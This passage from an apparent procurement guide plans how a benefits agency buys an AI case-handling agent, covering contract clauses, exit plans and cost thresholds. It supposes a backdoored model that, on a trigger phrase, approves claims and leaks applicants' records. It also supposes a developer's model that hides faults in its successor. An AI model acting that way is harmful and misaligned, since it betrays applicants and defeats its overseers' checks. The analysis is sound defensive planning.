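An attacker corrupts the model before the agency receives it, perhaps by planting examples in the training data. The agent works normally until an application contains a particular phrase. It then approves the claim and copies other applicants' records into a letter to the attacker.

The tampering happens upstream, but the purchase is a link in the scenario because it gives the attacker access to money and records. The agency's 500 test cases won't contain the phrase, so the agent will pass them. Limiting what a corrupted agent could do is therefore more useful than relying on those tests. The agency can keep payments in a separate system that the agent can't control, and let the agent open only the file it is working on.

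Bidders should supply the results of their latest authorised attack test and say who can alter the model. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can also provide a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file. A matching fingerprint would show that the file hasn't changed since the supplier recorded it, but not that it was clean then. The trigger could be an unexplained change in the fingerprint, or the same bank account appearing in more than three applications.

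The officer can start from existing contract wording. An annex to the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) lists attacks on training data and on pre-trained components, and calls for measures against them "where appropriate". The procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the corresponding article "an empty shell" because it leaves all the substance to annexes that are blank or nearly blank. That seems slightly harsh, since the list is some help to an officer unfamiliar with these attacks. But an agency that signs the clauses without completing the annex will have nothing specific to test.

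The loss is $8 million: $2 million in false payments, $5 million to notify 500,000 people and $1 million for the investigation. The law firm Gowling WLG advises buyers to match liability to practical control. On that principle, the supplier should pay for losses caused by a model corrupted in its care, and the agency should pay for losses that depended on permissions it didn't need to grant.

### The agency forgets how to do the work

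The agent performs well for two years, so the agency stops replacing caseworkers who leave. New employees learn to supervise the agent but never decide a case from start to finish. In the fourth year the supplier triples its price or goes bankrupt, and the agency can't manage without the agent.

This purchase is the main link in the chain, and the buyer controls most of what follows. Arkansas had a related problem with an algorithm that set home-care benefits. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over it, told Axios that nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked until more than a year and a half after the state began using it. Arkansas apparently started without this knowledge, whereas the invented agency lets it lapse, but in both cases staff can't check the system's decisions.

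The agency could lose its written rules as well as its skills. According to StateScoop, the computer systems that handle benefits translate federal, state and local policies into code. If the supplier puts each policy change straight into the agent's instructions, those instructions may become the only complete record of how the agency decides cases.

An exit plan should therefore cover more than applicants' data. Morgan Lewis' *Building exit rights and portability into AI deals* (2026) suggests checking the contract for rights to prompts, workflows and evaluation datasets, and for an express duty to cooperate with a replacement supplier. The UK Government's *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025), included in a real tender, requires a supplier to keep records detailed enough for a replacement to "understand how the Supplier provides the Services".

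New York City is making this kind of exit. According to Stratman in the New York Daily News, the city is ending its contract with the consulting firm McKinsey for an AI tool used on SNAP cases and taking the work in-house. But the tool looks for mismatches before a person processes the case, so the city still has staff who can do the processing. Taking the work back from an agent that makes the decisions itself would be much harder.

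A supplier's promise can't keep the agency's own staff practised at deciding applications. Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), an Australian law firm, similarly criticises the Australian government's model AI clauses for not recognising the buyer's role in using AI safely. The officer would therefore have to put the staffing commitment in the agency's budget, and could use a yearly drill to test whether staff can decide 300 applications in a day. If they can't, the agency starts hiring. The drill should take place at least a year before the contract renewal it informs, to leave time for a new competition.

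If the agency has to stop the agent for six months, it will receive about 87,500 more applications than its staff can handle. Temporary workers at $60 an application would cost $5.25 million, and recruiting and training them would bring the loss to $6 million.

### A developer loses control of its own research

The developer uses AI to do its research, and each model helps build a better one. One model starts acting against the developer's intentions and hides faults in its successor. The developer notices too late to prevent harm to society as a whole.

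The purchase plays almost no part in this scenario, because the danger arises inside the developer, where a buyer has almost no influence. Even if the whole $2 million a year reached a developer with Anthropic's revenue, it would be about 0.003% of that revenue. The buyer also could not check whether the developer was meeting a requirement not to lose control of its AI.

The European clauses don't cover this risk either, because they apply only to risks that the supplier can reasonably reduce through the design or development of the AI system, or by providing technical information.

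Under the break-even rule, a larger loss doesn't make up for not knowing r, the share of the loss a clause would remove. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the clause costs $50,000. If the clause removes a millionth of the loss, it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%. If it removes a billionth, the break-even probability is 500%, so the clause can never pay for itself. Nobody can say which share is closer to the truth, or whether the true share is zero. An officer could justify or reject almost any clause by choosing r, so the rule gives no usable answer here.

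The officer can still ask for published independent audits of the developer, which takes little effort but may change nothing. An incident might also lead a government to impose restrictions that take a model offline, as happened to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The exit plan helps here, because an agency with a working fallback could keep paying benefits through a shutdown, whatever caused it.

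### Draft wording

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) describe a three-step method for turning an ethical principle into a requirement and then a contract clause. Their example clause requires a case-handling system to let a person override any AI recommendation and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. They leave testing of the method to future work. The same steps work for a scenario if the officer starts from a link in the scenario's chain of events instead of a principle.

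| Scenario | Evidence before award | Draft wording |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | Developer, model version, results on 500 old applications | "The agent shall use only the model version named in Annex 1 until the agency has tested a new version on its own cases and approved it in writing." |
| Shared failure | Weekly approval rates from a trial | "If the approval rate in any calendar week is more than 1.5 percentage points below the average of the previous 12 weeks, the agent shall pass all refusals to staff until the director of benefits approves a restart in writing." |
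| Tampering | Attack test, list of who can alter the model | "The agent shall have no permission to release payments or change bank details, and shall open only the file it is working on. The agency may test these limits without notice." |
| Lost ability | A sample handover file | "Every six months the supplier shall hand over all instructions, workflows, test cases and logs in a format that the agency can open without the supplier's software." |
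| Loss of control | Published audits of the developer, if any | No requirement aimed at the risk itself |

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* contains terms close to the first two drafts. The seller may use only an approved underlying model and needs written approval for changes that would break the agreed specification, such as a change in the model's ownership or country of origin. A newer version from the same developer could satisfy both terms, so the officer would have to write the version number into the specification. The European clauses have a similar gap, because they allow an extra audit after a "Substantial Modification" but define that term to exclude changes the supplier planned in its original assessment.

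Bidders may refuse the first draft of the clause, because a supplier can't keep using a version that the developer has switched off. If they do, the officer could instead accept early notice of a change, with staff taking over refusals until the agency has run its test.

The Australian template also requires a "circuit-breaker" that lets the buyer stop the system immediately. For off-the-shelf products, the seller must also stop the system as soon as it learns of an incident. For systems that the seller configures or builds, the seller must contact the buyer before stopping the system if an immediate stop would cause irreversible harm worse than the harm from continuing. A benefits agency should want that exception for both kinds of system. Pausing only refusals goes further, because the parties agree on the less harmful response before anything goes wrong.

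The template requires the seller to help transfer the service when the contract ends and, if asked, to train staff. It leaves the length of this help blank, but notes that the default on a related government panel is three months. The invented agency expects to need six, so it should enter six months.

Adding more clauses won't necessarily make the agency safer. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the strictest contract doesn't guarantee protection. The officer therefore needs to know which measures are worth defending in negotiations.

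### Which measures pay for themselves

The first threshold below counts only the agency's own losses. The second also counts harm to other people.

| Measure | Cost over five years | Share of loss removed | Agency's loss | Threshold | With wider harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every new version | $120,000 | 50% | $3 million | 8% | 4% | Passes on own losses |
| Pause refusals automatically | $150,000 | 70% | $3 million | 7% | 3% | Passes on own losses |
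| Limit payments and file access | $80,000 | 50% | $8 million | 2% | Lower | Passes on own losses |
| Have experts search the model for hidden behaviour every year | $500,000 | 20% | $8 million | 31% | 0.8% | Passes only if wider harm counts |
| Exit plan with a yearly drill | $150,000 | 50% | $6 million | 5% | 0.8% | Passes on own losses |
| Decide 5% of applications by hand | $1.25 million | 30% | $6 million | 69% | 12% | Passes only if wider harm counts |
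| Clause against loss of control | $50,000 | Unknown | Unknown | None | None | The rule gives no answer |

For the first two rows, wider harm means $3,000 for each of the 1,200 families wrongly refused benefits. For the exit plan and the work by hand, it means $500 for each of the 60,000 households that receive their benefits late. A public agency exists to serve these people, so it has good reason to count their losses even though those losses don't appear in its budget.

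The expert search is different because most of the benefit goes to other states. If all 40 states could each lose $8 million from the same corrupted model, the total potential loss is $320 million and the threshold falls to 0.8%. Splitting the $500,000 bill, at $12,500 per state, lowers each state's threshold to the same 0.8%. A joint purchase would therefore keep one state from paying for a search that mostly benefits the others.

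The table treats each measure as the agency's only purchase. Pausing refusals would reduce the expected loss from a shared failure to $900,000. Testing every new version would then have to prevent enough of the remaining loss to cover its cost, which raises its threshold from 8% to 27%. If the families' losses count too, the threshold is about 12%. An officer with a tight budget should probably buy the pause first and test only major versions.

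The size of the loss matters just as much. Under a 2025 law, most states with SNAP payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the benefits themselves. Maryland's rate of 13.64% in fiscal 2024 could cost it up to $240 million a year, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *State eyes AI for benefits efficiency* (2026). Suppose the invented agency pays out $400 million a year, and a faulty update makes the agent miscalculate enough benefits to raise the state's share by 5 percentage points. That would add $20 million to the loss, and testing new versions would pay for itself if the chance of such a failure were about 1%.

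The four measures that pass when only the agency's own losses are counted cost $500,000 together, or 5% of the contract price. The agency could defend all four to an auditor who had never heard of long-range AI scenarios.

### The same questions for a writing assistant

Now suppose the agency buys a writing assistant for 500 office staff. It suggests wording for internal documents, and a person reads each suggestion before using it. In *A Risk-Based Approach to AI Procurement*, published by The Regulatory Review, two members of the Responsible AI Institute argue that contract requirements should depend on a system's risk level. The six questions lead to the same conclusion.

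| Scenario | What happens in this office | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared failure | Staff write without help for a week | None |
| Tampering | The assistant leaks documents it can read | Limit its access to folders and outside systems |
| Lost ability | Some people write a little more slowly | None |
| Loss of control | The purchase is hardly a link | None |

If a shared failure wastes ten minutes of each person's day for a week, the agency loses about $17,000 at $40 an hour. A $150,000 exit plan that halved this loss would have a threshold of about 1,800%, so it could never pay for itself. Limiting folder access might cost $5,000 and halve a $400,000 loss from leaked personnel files. That gives a threshold of 2.5%, just below the bottom of the staff's range for tampering.

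The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has agencies mark a product as external if it affects citizens or businesses, and as internal otherwise. This is a sensible first filter, but the officer should still ask what an internal product can read. If the agency later lets the assistant send letters to applicants without a person checking them, a shared failure could affect thousands of people, and the officer would have to fill in the table again.
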